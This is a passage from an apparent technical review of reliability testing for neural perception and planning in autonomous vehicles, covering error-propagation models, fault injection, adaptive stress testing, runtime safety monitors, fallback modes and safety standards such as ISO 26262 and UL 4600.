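The baseline covers the module's own errors, which it would make even with perfect input. The other two parts cover errors that begin in a detection module. In a follow-up paper, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, give the precise form. Each earlier error in a detection module, at time *t*ⱼ, adds this amount to the intensity at time *t*:

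α × exp[−β × (*t* − *t*ⱼ)]

Here α is the size of the jump in the error rate just after the detection error, and β determines how quickly the effect fades as new sensor data arrive. If α is zero, errors in that detection module don't spread.

Suppose the baseline is 0.01 errors per second, α is 0.5 per second and β is 2 per second. The camera module misses a car, and one second later the locating module makes an error. At that moment the missed car still adds 0.5 × e⁻² ≈ 0.068 to the intensity, nearly seven times the baseline. The probability that the locating module would have made this error anyway is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.068), or about 13%. The log contains only the times of the errors, not their causes, so the estimation program calculates such probabilities for every error, uses them to improve its estimates of the baseline, α and β, and repeats until the estimates settle.

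Simpler models treat each module's errors as independent of the other modules. According to the review by Pan, Hong and Xie, these models fitted the 2024 data worse because errors in the locating module depend on earlier errors in the detection modules. An independent model predicts the same error rate just after a missed detection as at any other moment of the same age, so it can't reproduce the clusters in the log. It also attributes errors that began in the detection modules to the locating module, so a developer who relied on it might spend months improving the wrong module.

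The injection probabilities in the follow-up paper imitated weather. In fog, for example, errors affected each detection module with probability 0.6. In snow, the probabilities were 0.4 for the camera and 0.25 for the LiDAR. Some runs had bad weather throughout, while others had two spells of it.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the baseline is constant, citing the strict standards that car makers have to meet, but those standards aren't evidence about any particular module. They also assume that the camera and LiDAR modules err independently once the weather is known. Their model adds the two triggered parts together, so it can't describe redundancy very well. If the locating module can tolerate the failure of one detector but not both, a double failure does more harm than the sum of two single ones.

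### From the simulator to a real car

All these results come from simulations, and a real car might behave differently. Tian and colleagues checked some of theirs on a vehicle running Apollo. They chose five faults that had often caused violations in simulation and could be reproduced without breaking expensive equipment. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned the LiDAR, moved the LiDAR, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of pedestrians and other cars.

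For each fault, they replayed ten of the simulated violations and repeated the exercise five times with a new selection. The average share that also occurred on the real vehicle was:

| Fault | Violations reproduced |
|---|---|
| Part of the lens covered | 60% |
| Dirt on the lens | 62% |
| LiDAR displaced | 80% |
| LiDAR turned | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that sensor faults have much the same effects on the road as in simulation. This fits the strong-light results, but about four in ten of the camera violations did not reappear on the road.

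The experiment also replayed only scenarios that had gone wrong in simulation, so it couldn't show how many of the others would go wrong on the road. A partly covered lens caused violations in about 26 of 100 simulated scenarios. If 60% of those would also happen on the road, that makes about 16 real violations. If one in ten of the other 74 scenarios would also fail on the road, the total rises to about 23, and if three in ten would, it rises to about 38. An engineer who wants to estimate a failure rate from simulated tests therefore has to replay some of the passes as well as the failures.

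### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, uses the term "triggering conditions" for circumstances such as low sun. These are specific conditions in a driving scenario that set off a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

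| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The developers can confirm that the car copes | Nobody has examined these, but they do no harm |
| Hazardous | The developers should change the design or restrict its use | The developers have to discover these |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups so small that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the braking car, low sun belongs in the unknown hazardous group until somebody tests it. The developers could then retrain the network or have the car switch to FALLBACK when the sun is in the lens.

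About half of FADE's faults, those caused by rain, light and other environmental conditions, fit this standard. A cracked lens or a LiDAR knocked out of position is a malfunction, which an older standard, ISO 26262, covers. The camera image is spoiled either way, so one experiment can provide evidence under both standards.

Injecting faults from a list works well for testing conditions that somebody has already thought of. It can still produce surprises, as when a slight yellow tint made Apollo drive through yellow traffic lights. But conditions missing from the list or the simulator remain unknown.

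The original text of UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. This provision requires a strategy, but it doesn't specify how reliably the strategy must work or require a measured failure rate in rain or glare.

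## Automated search for the conditions that cause failure

A search program can test combinations of conditions that nobody listed in advance. It tries each combination in a simulator and uses the result to choose the next one.

### Finding failures and estimating their probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines three tasks for such programs. Let *x* be the whole sequence of disturbances in a simulated run, such as sensor noise and a pedestrian's movements, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability of that sequence in real use.

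- Falsification means finding any *x* that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*).
- Failure probability estimation means adding up *p*(*x*) over every *x* that makes the system fail.

FADE, which adjusted sensor faults until Apollo broke a safety rule, is a falsification tool.

A program can find failures, even the most likely one, without measuring how often the system fails. Suppose braking system A can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in 10,000 per encounter. System B can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million. B's failures add up to 1%, so B fails 100 times as often as A. But an engineer who compared only their most likely failures would choose B, because A's single failure is 100 times as likely as any one of B's.

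A search that finds no failures doesn't show that failures are rare. The zero-failure rule requires runs drawn at random from ordinary use, but a search program is designed to choose unusual ones.

Estimating the probability of failure requires a different method, such as random sampling or importance sampling. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a program that trains neural networks to predict the probability of failure from each starting situation. The program uses these predictions to choose the next test and uses the test results to correct the predictions. When results are scarce, it adds importance sampling.

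### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. The fullest account comes from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, who developed it for aircraft. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program plays the part of an adversary, and a search goes like this:

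1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
2. The program chooses a disturbance for the next time step.
3. The simulator advances one step. It returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed.
4. The program receives a reward and chooses the next disturbance, until the system fails or time runs out.
5. The program updates its estimate of which choices earn the most reward, and starts again.

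The aim is to maximise the probability of the whole path, on condition that it ends in a failure:

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × …

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, and *s*ₜ is the simulator's state at that step. The reward for each step is the logarithm of its probability. At the end of the run, the program receives a fixed bonus if the system failed. Otherwise, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, which is how far the run was from a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the path with the highest total reward is the most likely failing path.

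In the invented braking car, suppose the program controls a pedestrian and the network's errors for four time steps. At each step it can leave things alone (probability about 0.95), make the network miss the pedestrian (0.05), or make the pedestrian sprint in front of the car (0.00001). Two of the possible paths end in a collision:

| Path | Probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian sprints out, then three ordinary steps | 0.00001 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0000086 | −11.7 |
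| One ordinary step, then three misses just as the car comes within stopping distance | 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00012 | −9.0 |

The three misses are 14 times as likely as the sprint, so AST would return the path that contains them. A falsification program might stop after finding the sprint, because it searches for any failure rather than the most likely one.

The answer is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities. If pedestrians sprinted out with probability 0.001, the order would be reversed. Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances at different times are independent. This makes three misses caused by lasting glare look much less likely than they are, unless the simulator includes the glare in its state.

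AST treats the system as a black box, so the tester doesn't need to know how it works inside. In the version for simulators with hidden states, the search program only chooses the seed, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator. Repeating the same seeds repeats the run exactly, so the program can return to a promising point and try a different continuation. It decides which continuation to try with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of choices and scores each one as follows:

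score = estimated reward + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of visits to that point in the tree, *n* is the number of times the program has tried this choice there, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for choices the program has rarely tried, which keeps the program from settling too early on the first failure it finds.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing (AST) on prototypes of ACAS X, a program that detects other aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X did not use a neural network, and the researchers had only the compiled program. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the program's advice.

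Adaptive stress testing (AST) found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst continuation, so the 18% is not a failure rate. They also quote official results for a later prototype, which had near collisions in about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters.

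Some failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the advice to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In several three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The program then assigned all three the same climb rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

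Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version of AST, which searches for situations where one system fails but another does not. It runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds. It rewards the search program when the system under test fails and penalises it when the baseline fails. The researchers compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 paths. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39.

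Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that this result agrees with random simulations, which also favour ACAS X. But the ratio of 28 to 39 doesn't measure relative risk, since the paths were selected and many shared a starting position. The differential search is more useful for checking an update. Developers who have retrained a camera network could use it to look for encounters that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

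### From aircraft to neural systems

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents it for ships. The method does not require the system under test to contain a neural network, and several well-known car experiments used a simple rule-based driver. Those experiments are better evidence about the search than about the reliability of combined systems.

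Monte Carlo tree search has also been useful for testing language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a program that writes test questions and checks the model's answers. The program combines a broad search for new subjects with a local search around known failures, and favours branches that often produce failures or that it has explored little. This helps uncover patterns in the model's mistakes. To find the most likely failures in the refund program, though, a tester would also need to know how often customers send each kind of message.

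### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) criticise AST for finding crashes that the car could not have prevented and for repeatedly finding the same type of failure. In one experiment, two simulated cars approached a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that ordinary AST returned, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

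One of two changes to the reward uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for deciding whether a driver responded properly to danger. For example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second that can brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity needs about 9 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time, so it must brake if it gets closer than that to a pedestrian in its path. The search counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. With this change, the car was partly at fault in every collision the search found, and in most of them it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time.

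The other change gives extra reward for a failure whose path lies far, on average, from the paths of earlier failures. In the experiment with two cars, this produced a more varied set:

| Type of failure | Ordinary AST | With reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

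The pedestrian still caused most of the failures, and Corso, Du and colleagues left combining the two changes for later work. Both changes also have drawbacks. With a reward for variety, the search no longer simply returns the most likely failures. The safety rules cover only how a driver responds once a situation has become dangerous, so a car may escape blame if it approached a crossing too fast and then braked as hard as it could.

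*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) similarly reports that, on all five systems tested, a search that rewarded variety found fewer failures than an ordinary search but more types of failure. For a developer looking for things to repair, finding several types of failure is usually more useful than finding many examples of one type.

Varying the tests also helps when nobody knows where the failures are. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) examines whether testing the hardest tasks is enough, and recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when those tasks reveal no failures.

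### Moving failures to a detailed simulator

AST may need thousands of runs, which takes a long time in a simulator that produces realistic images and sensor data. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer therefore search in a faster, less detailed simulator first, then transfer the failures to a detailed one (*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2021).

Replaying a failure from the less detailed simulator in the detailed one may not reproduce it, because a small difference between the two may turn a collision into a near miss. The method therefore starts the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of the failing path and searches from there, which is fairly easy because the car is already close to a collision. Once the search finds a failure, the method moves the starting point back four steps and searches again, until it reaches the beginning of the path.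 If five starting points in a row produce no failure, it rejects the original failure as a product of the less detailed simulator.

In four comparisons, the transferred search needed far fewer detailed steps than a search that used only the detailed simulator:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps after transfer | Detailed steps without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
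| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter to track the pedestrian | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated LiDAR perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the first three comparisons, the total number of steps went up, so the transfer saves time only if the less detailed steps are much faster than the detailed ones. With the missing filter, for instance, a less detailed step would have to take less than about 23% as long as a detailed one.

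Koren and colleagues also found a failure using NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, after 4,060 detailed steps and ten hours. At that speed, the roughly 45,000 steps that the direct search usually needed would take more than four days. The simulated driver was still the simple rule-based one, so the trial showed that the search can run on such a simulator, but not that it can find weaknesses in a driving network.

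The transfer is also biased towards failures that exist in both simulators. If the low-fidelity simulator gives the control software every pedestrian's position directly, without a camera image, it can't reproduce failures caused by low sun. Koren and colleagues say that AST doesn't aim to estimate the total probability of failure, and that this bias could make such an estimate much too low.

### Searching for the network's mistakes

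SimsV searches for scenes in which the perception networks make mistakes, then checks whether those mistakes lead to an accident. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) used it on Apollo 7.0 in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The tool changes a scene at random, for instance by adding a pedestrian or turning a car around, and runs it for five seconds. If the new scene scores better than the old one, the tool keeps it for further changes.

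Pham and colleagues tried two scores: the average number of obstacles that Apollo failed to detect, and the number of newly activated neurons, meaning neurons in the perception networks whose output passed a threshold for the first time. The two scores led to different scenes, and activating more neurons did not lead to more undetected obstacles. A tester who uses neuron activation as a guide may therefore activate many new neurons without finding more of the network's mistakes.

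In the neuron-guided runs with both camera and LiDAR, the system detected cars in a median of about 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. Pham and colleagues then selected suspicious scenes from 1,200 rounds and let them run for up to 45 seconds. They report 11 bad outcomes, including eight collisions.

Before one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds. Detection became reliable half a second before the crash, too late for the car to stop. The braking controller would also handle this pattern poorly. Even if the misses were independent, the chance of the network missing the pedestrian in all of any three given frames would be about one in six.

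Another collision involved both the network and Apollo's written rules. Apollo plans a path around a pedestrian it detects more than 15 metres away, and stops if it detects one closer than that on its planned path. Here, it did not detect the pedestrian while planning the path or at close range, so neither rule applied.

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method that searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of driving scenario and network behaviour. MLCSHE looks for mistakes that would be dangerous if a network made them, whereas SimsV only finds mistakes that the current networks make. For the braking car, three misses in a row might be harmless when the pedestrian is far away but dangerous near stopping distance. Knowing this boundary would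 help engineers design a monitor that triggers FALLBACK in time.

There are too many combinations of scenarios and network behaviours to try them all. A single 30-frame scenario has more than a billion possible sequences of "obstacle" and "no obstacle". MLCSHE therefore keeps one collection of scenarios and another of network behaviours. It simulates pairs drawn from the two collections and scores each member by how its pairs perform. It then combines and alters the best members of each collection to produce the next generation.

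Sharifi and colleagues define the boundary by a chosen probability of breaking a safety rule. They do this because pedestrians move at random in CARLA, the simulator they used, and the same combination can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. In tests on Pylot, an open-source driving system, MLCSHE found significantly more separate boundary regions than random search or a standard evolutionary algorithm. An engineer would still have to measure how often the real network's behaviour crosses the boundary.

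### When a failure needs a sequence of states

Many searches use the distance to a collision as a guide, but with a state machine this distance may not change until the last moment. In the braking controller, the first two missed frames only move the count to TRACK-1 and TRACK-2 and don't affect the car's motion, so the distance is the same after zero, one or two misses. AST would score the runs with misses lower, because it subtracts about 3 points for each miss, which is unlikely, and 0.05 for an ordinary frame.

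If misses occur independently in 5% of frames, a tester would need 8,000 random attempts on average to get misses in three given frames. A search program that can read the controller's state and receives a reward for reaching a new one would need about 60. It reaches TRACK-1 after about 20 attempts, saves that run, and returns to the same point to continue. It reaches TRACK-2 after about 20 more attempts and gets the last miss after another 20. The search finds the failure in fewer attempts but does not change its probability, which is still one in 8,000.

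The search was easier in the ACAS X experiments because each piece of advice changed an aircraft's path, and so usually the distance between the aircraft. In one TCAS failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times as the program gave advice and then reversed it. The search could find this sequence partly because the intermediate steps affected how close the aircraft came.

Other search algorithms move step by step towards a chosen target state, which requires a measure of the distance between states. Lee and colleagues point out that it is unclear what measure to use when a state mixes different kinds of values. For instance, there is no obvious way to compare the difference between TRACK and BRAKE with 10 metres of road.

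Rewarding new states avoids this problem, because the program only has to check whether a state is new. The survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues describes adding a coverage term to the score that guides a search. Koren and colleagues mention an earlier version of AST based on Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the states it has reached and returns to them to explore further. A tester can also reward coverage of the written requirements. Pham and colleagues cite a tool by Sun and colleagues that does this to look for violations of traffic law.

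Reaching a new state does not always bring the program closer to a failure. TRACK-2, for example, is harmless if the pedestrian has already crossed the road. A tester of the braking controller would therefore do better to reward new combinations of state and situation, such as TRACK-2 with a pedestrian just outside stopping distance. But the number of combinations grows quickly as speeds, distances and weather are added, so the tester has to decide which differences to count.

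## Experiments on monitors and fallback modes

Some failures will remain when the car goes on sale, however long engineers search for them. Many designs therefore rely on a monitor and a fallback mode, and engineers can test both by injecting the faults that the monitor should catch.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the other one can; in a car, it may only be able to stop.

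Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car may cover another 8 metres first. As long as the trusted controller takes over at least 48 metres before an obstacle, the car will stop in time, whatever the network wanted to do. (The margin must be slightly larger if the network can accelerate during the delay.)

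This argument holds under three conditions:

- The monitor knows the true state of the car and its surroundings, including the distance to the obstacle.
- It switches early enough to allow for every delay.
- The trusted controller is safe from the state in which it takes over. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 100 metres, and taking over at 48 would be too late.

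Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. Their monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, an instability index. The trusted controller should always be able to recover the balance while the index is below 1, so the monitor takes control from the neural network when the index reaches 1. To check this limit, they varied their model of the pendulum by 5% and simulated recoveries from many points along the boundary. The trusted controller succeeded every time, though they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

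They also admit a gap in the second condition. One bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, so a strict guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited, their boundary was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

### When the monitor relies on the same network

All three conditions can fail if the monitor gets its information from the camera network. If low sun hides a pedestrian and the network reports "no obstacle", the monitor does not switch. If the network first detects the pedestrian at 30 metres, the monitor switches immediately, but the car needs 48 metres to stop. A fallback that steers to the roadside also depends on correctly detecting whether the way is clear. An error can make an accident worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while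 pulling over in 2023.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor with this weakness. The experiments used neural planners, which choose a car's path from sensor data and predict where other road users will go. A plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within a metre of another road user's actual position in the recording. The monitor applied the same rule to the positions the planner itself had predicted.

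With a planner called UniAD, 58% of the monitor's alarms were correct when it detected half of the collisions, but only 19% were correct when it detected 70% of them. In many dangerous cases, the planner predicted that nobody would be near the planned path, so the monitor gave those cases a score of zero, the same as harmless ones.

In their second experiment, Nesti and colleagues tested a small rover in a corridor, using a monitor that relies on LiDAR distances instead of the camera. These distances need no neural network to interpret them. The monitor limits the rover's speed near obstacles and stops it when they are very close. But the neural network steers by the same LiDAR distances, and the camera is used only to detect a sign at the end of the course. A LiDAR knocked out of position would therefore give incorrect data to both the network and the monitor, a common-cause failure.

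### Coverage depends on the mixture of faults

A monitor that detects a fault has done only half the job, because the fallback must then bring the system to safety:

coverage = probability of detection × probability of safe recovery after detection

Testers estimate coverage by injecting faults and dividing the number the system handles safely by the number that caused an error. If the system handles all of 300 randomly chosen faults, testers can use the zero-failure rule to claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. The claim applies only to faults drawn from the same mixture.

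Suppose a monitor on the hypothetical braking car catches 99% of injected sensor dropouts, in which the camera delivers no frames. It catches only 40% of confident misclassifications, in which the network outputs "no obstacle" with high confidence. Suppose also that the fallback always works once the monitor triggers it.

| Dropouts | Confident misclassifications | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
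| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 | 93.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.40 | 45.9% |

The monitor is the same in both rows. If the car has one fault per 100 hours, a fault gets past the monitor every 1,450 hours with the first mixture and every 185 hours with the second. The coverage figure depends on the mixture as much as on the monitor, and a tester can raise it by injecting more dropouts. It is therefore better to report coverage separately for each type of fault and weight the results later, as with an operational profile.

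Recovery can also differ between faults. If the monitor tends to detect misclassifications late, so that the fallback succeeds in only 75% of detected cases, coverage of misclassifications falls from 40% to 30%, and coverage for the second mixture falls to 36.9%.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

One way to look for misclassifications is out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input resembles the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign.

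A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. It may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume it has never seen, then miss an ordinary pedestrian in a kind of glare that was common in its training data. Wrong outputs also aren't always dangerous. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, mentions a car that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian and stops, which it should do for an animal too.

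Advani, Hogale and Kumar measured how much the difference matters for VAD, a neural planner that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. VAD failed on 1,606 of 5,119 recorded frames.

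Each monitor gave every frame a risk score. The table shows how often a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 50%.

| Basis of the risk score | Failure scored higher |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the front-camera data inside VAD | 50.0% |
| Unfamiliarity of VAD's internal overhead view | 52.6% |
| VAD's internal planning data, with training on past failures | 84.4% |
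| The car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, with training on past failures | 90.0% |

Unfamiliarity was almost useless here, but it worked better for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes, where it reached 64% to 73%. A monitor that was trained on LaneSegNet's past errors and used only the finished lane maps reached 82.5%.

If the best VAD monitor rejects the highest-scoring 20% of frames, the failure rate falls from 31.4% across all frames to 17.1% among those that remain. The monitor then catches about 910 failures and misses about 700, and roughly one in nine of its alarms is false.

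Even the 90% may overstate how well the monitor recognises danger, because a plan can count as a failure just for being slower or faster than the human driver. When Advani and colleagues trained monitors to predict whether the car would come within a metre of a road user, the best result was about 70%. For plans that ended in the wrong direction, the best result was 92%, but using the driving command alone gave almost 80%, because these errors mostly happened in turns. On sharply curved paths, all the monitors did little better than guessing. The car never drove any of the planned paths, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning would have prevented an accident.

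### False alarms and warning time

Xiong and colleagues developed RiskMonitor, a better monitor than the simple check on the planner's predictions. It learns from past plans which kinds lead to collisions, using the planner's internal data as well as its predictions. On recorded drives with four planners, it found half of the collisions, and 47% to 63% of its alarms were correct.

In a simulator that stages dangerous encounters, 95% of RiskMonitor's alarms for UniAD were correct, compared with 63% on the recorded drives at the same detection rate. But collisions made up about 50% of the simulated cases and only 8% of the recorded ones. These figures imply that RiskMonitor raised a false alarm in about 2.6% of the harmless cases in both tests, so the higher share of correct alarms came from the higher proportion of collisions. If one plan in 10,000 led to a collision on real roads, RiskMonitor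 would raise about 500 false alarms for every correct one.

Counting separate events gives similar results. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes. An alarm could count as a detection starting three seconds before the episode. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared takes 2.8 seconds to stop, so many alarms could count as detections and still come too late for the car to stop in time.

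Xiong and colleagues had the simulated car brake to a stop when the monitor reported a high risk. In these tests, which do not measure crash rates in ordinary driving, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is good evidence that many warnings came early enough to help, although more than a third of the collisions remained.

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes a monitor that tries to gain time by forecasting a safety measure, such as how far a taxiing aircraft will stray from the centre line. Of the four forecasting networks tested in simulation, the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations. The forecasts give a range of possible values, so an engineer can make the monitor more cautious by setting it to raise the alarm when a pessimistic value breaks the limit. This reduces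 missed hazards but adds false alarms.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between false alarms and speed, comparing detection delay with the average time to a false alarm. Suppose a monitor's score is too high in 1% of harmless frames, independently, at 30 frames a second. If one high score triggers an alarm, false alarms occur about every three seconds. If three in a row are required, false alarms occur about nine hours apart, and detection takes less than a tenth of a second longer. But high scores tend to cluster, for the same reasons that missed pedestrians do, so the real improvement would be smaller.

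### Forcing every entry to and exit from fallback

Even a perfect alarm is useless if the fallback does the wrong thing. To test this on the invented car, we add a monitor that outputs a risk score between 0 and 1 and can also trigger FALLBACK. The controller can now enter FALLBACK from CRUISE, TRACK or BRAKE, either because the camera stops or because the score is too high. The tester should force all six combinations of state and cause.

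One case exposes a mistake in the original rules. If the camera fails while the car is braking hard for a pedestrian, the "any state" rule moves the controller from BRAKE to FALLBACK, where the car only slows down instead of braking hard. The designers should let BRAKE finish before the controller enters FALLBACK.

Exits from the fallback mode need the same attention. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the trusted controller in the traditional Simplex architecture stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. Newer designs often switch back. In the braking car, the tester should try three endings: the driver takes over, the driver doesn't respond, and the alarm clears so that normal driving resumes. The third can go wrong if the controller returns to CRUISE, where it has no obstacle on record. A controller that entered FALLBACK from TRACK should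 keep the pedestrian on record and return to TRACK.

Flicker occurs when the score hovers around the limit. A controller that enters FALLBACK above 0.8 and leaves it below 0.8 would change mode 30 times a second if the score alternated between 0.79 and 0.81 from frame to frame. Nesti and colleagues prevented this in their pendulum by using two limits. The trusted controller takes over at an index of 1 and gives control back only below 0.1. The tester can replay a score that alternates around each limit, then one that swings slowly past both, since two limits won't stop flicker caused by the wider swings.

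The last group of tests adds a second fault during recovery. The tester might disable the range sensor while the car is slowing down, restart the camera with a frozen image, delay the brake command, or trigger another alarm as control returns to the network. Six entries, three endings, four second faults and three injection times for each second fault make 216 runs at a single speed. An automated simulator can run all of these, but the tester still needs an oracle to check where the car stopped, whether it kept the obstacle on record, and what state the controller ended in.

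Nesti and colleagues forced several of these transitions on real hardware. When they pushed the pendulum, the trusted controller recovered it and handed control back. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within the LiDAR's 0.1-second cycle. They also doubled the maximum speed the network could command, and the monitor slowed the rover in the bends. These were single demonstrations with one kind of disturbance at a time, so they don't establish a failure rate or show how the systems would handle a second fault.

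### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard covering malfunctions in road vehicles, recommends fault injection as one way to test safety mechanisms, most strongly where the risk is highest. These mechanisms must detect a fault and react before it can cause a hazard. For electronic hardware in the highest risk class, the standard also sets a target that at least 99% of the relevant failure rate come from faults that are safe, controlled by a mechanism, or harmful only in combination with another fault.

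That calculation weights each type of fault by how often it occurs, which is possible because engineers have failure rates for chips and other parts. Nobody has comparable rates for a network's misclassifications. Tambon and colleagues noted in 2021 that ISO 26262 did not account for the special features of machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, consider protection elsewhere in the design, such as a monitor, and support their safety argument with evidence from testing and operation. They have to justify for themselves how good the monitor must be.

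UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports every claim with evidence. It doesn't prescribe a particular fault-injection test or pass mark. A developer who claims that the fallback makes the car safe must give evidence, which should include the mix of faults used to calculate any coverage figure.

This flexibility suits systems that differ widely, but it leaves much for the developer and the assessor to decide. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that the standards offered only high-level principles for learned components and left concrete methods open to interpretation.

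### Building safe systems around learned components

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, examines the same problem. It contrasts the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that safety-critical systems commonly require, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone. Engineers must design the whole system to meet the target even though its learned components do not. The committee suggests fault detection, additional sensors such as radar and LiDAR, and networks that reliably estimate their own uncertainty.

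The comparison is loose because the 97% refers to single images, while safety targets usually refer to hours of operation. As a rough guide, if a network is wrong in 3% of cases and every error is dangerous, the other safeguards must let through no more than one error in 30 million. Masking would relax this requirement considerably, but RiskMonitor and the best VAD monitor missed about half of the failures at the settings described above.

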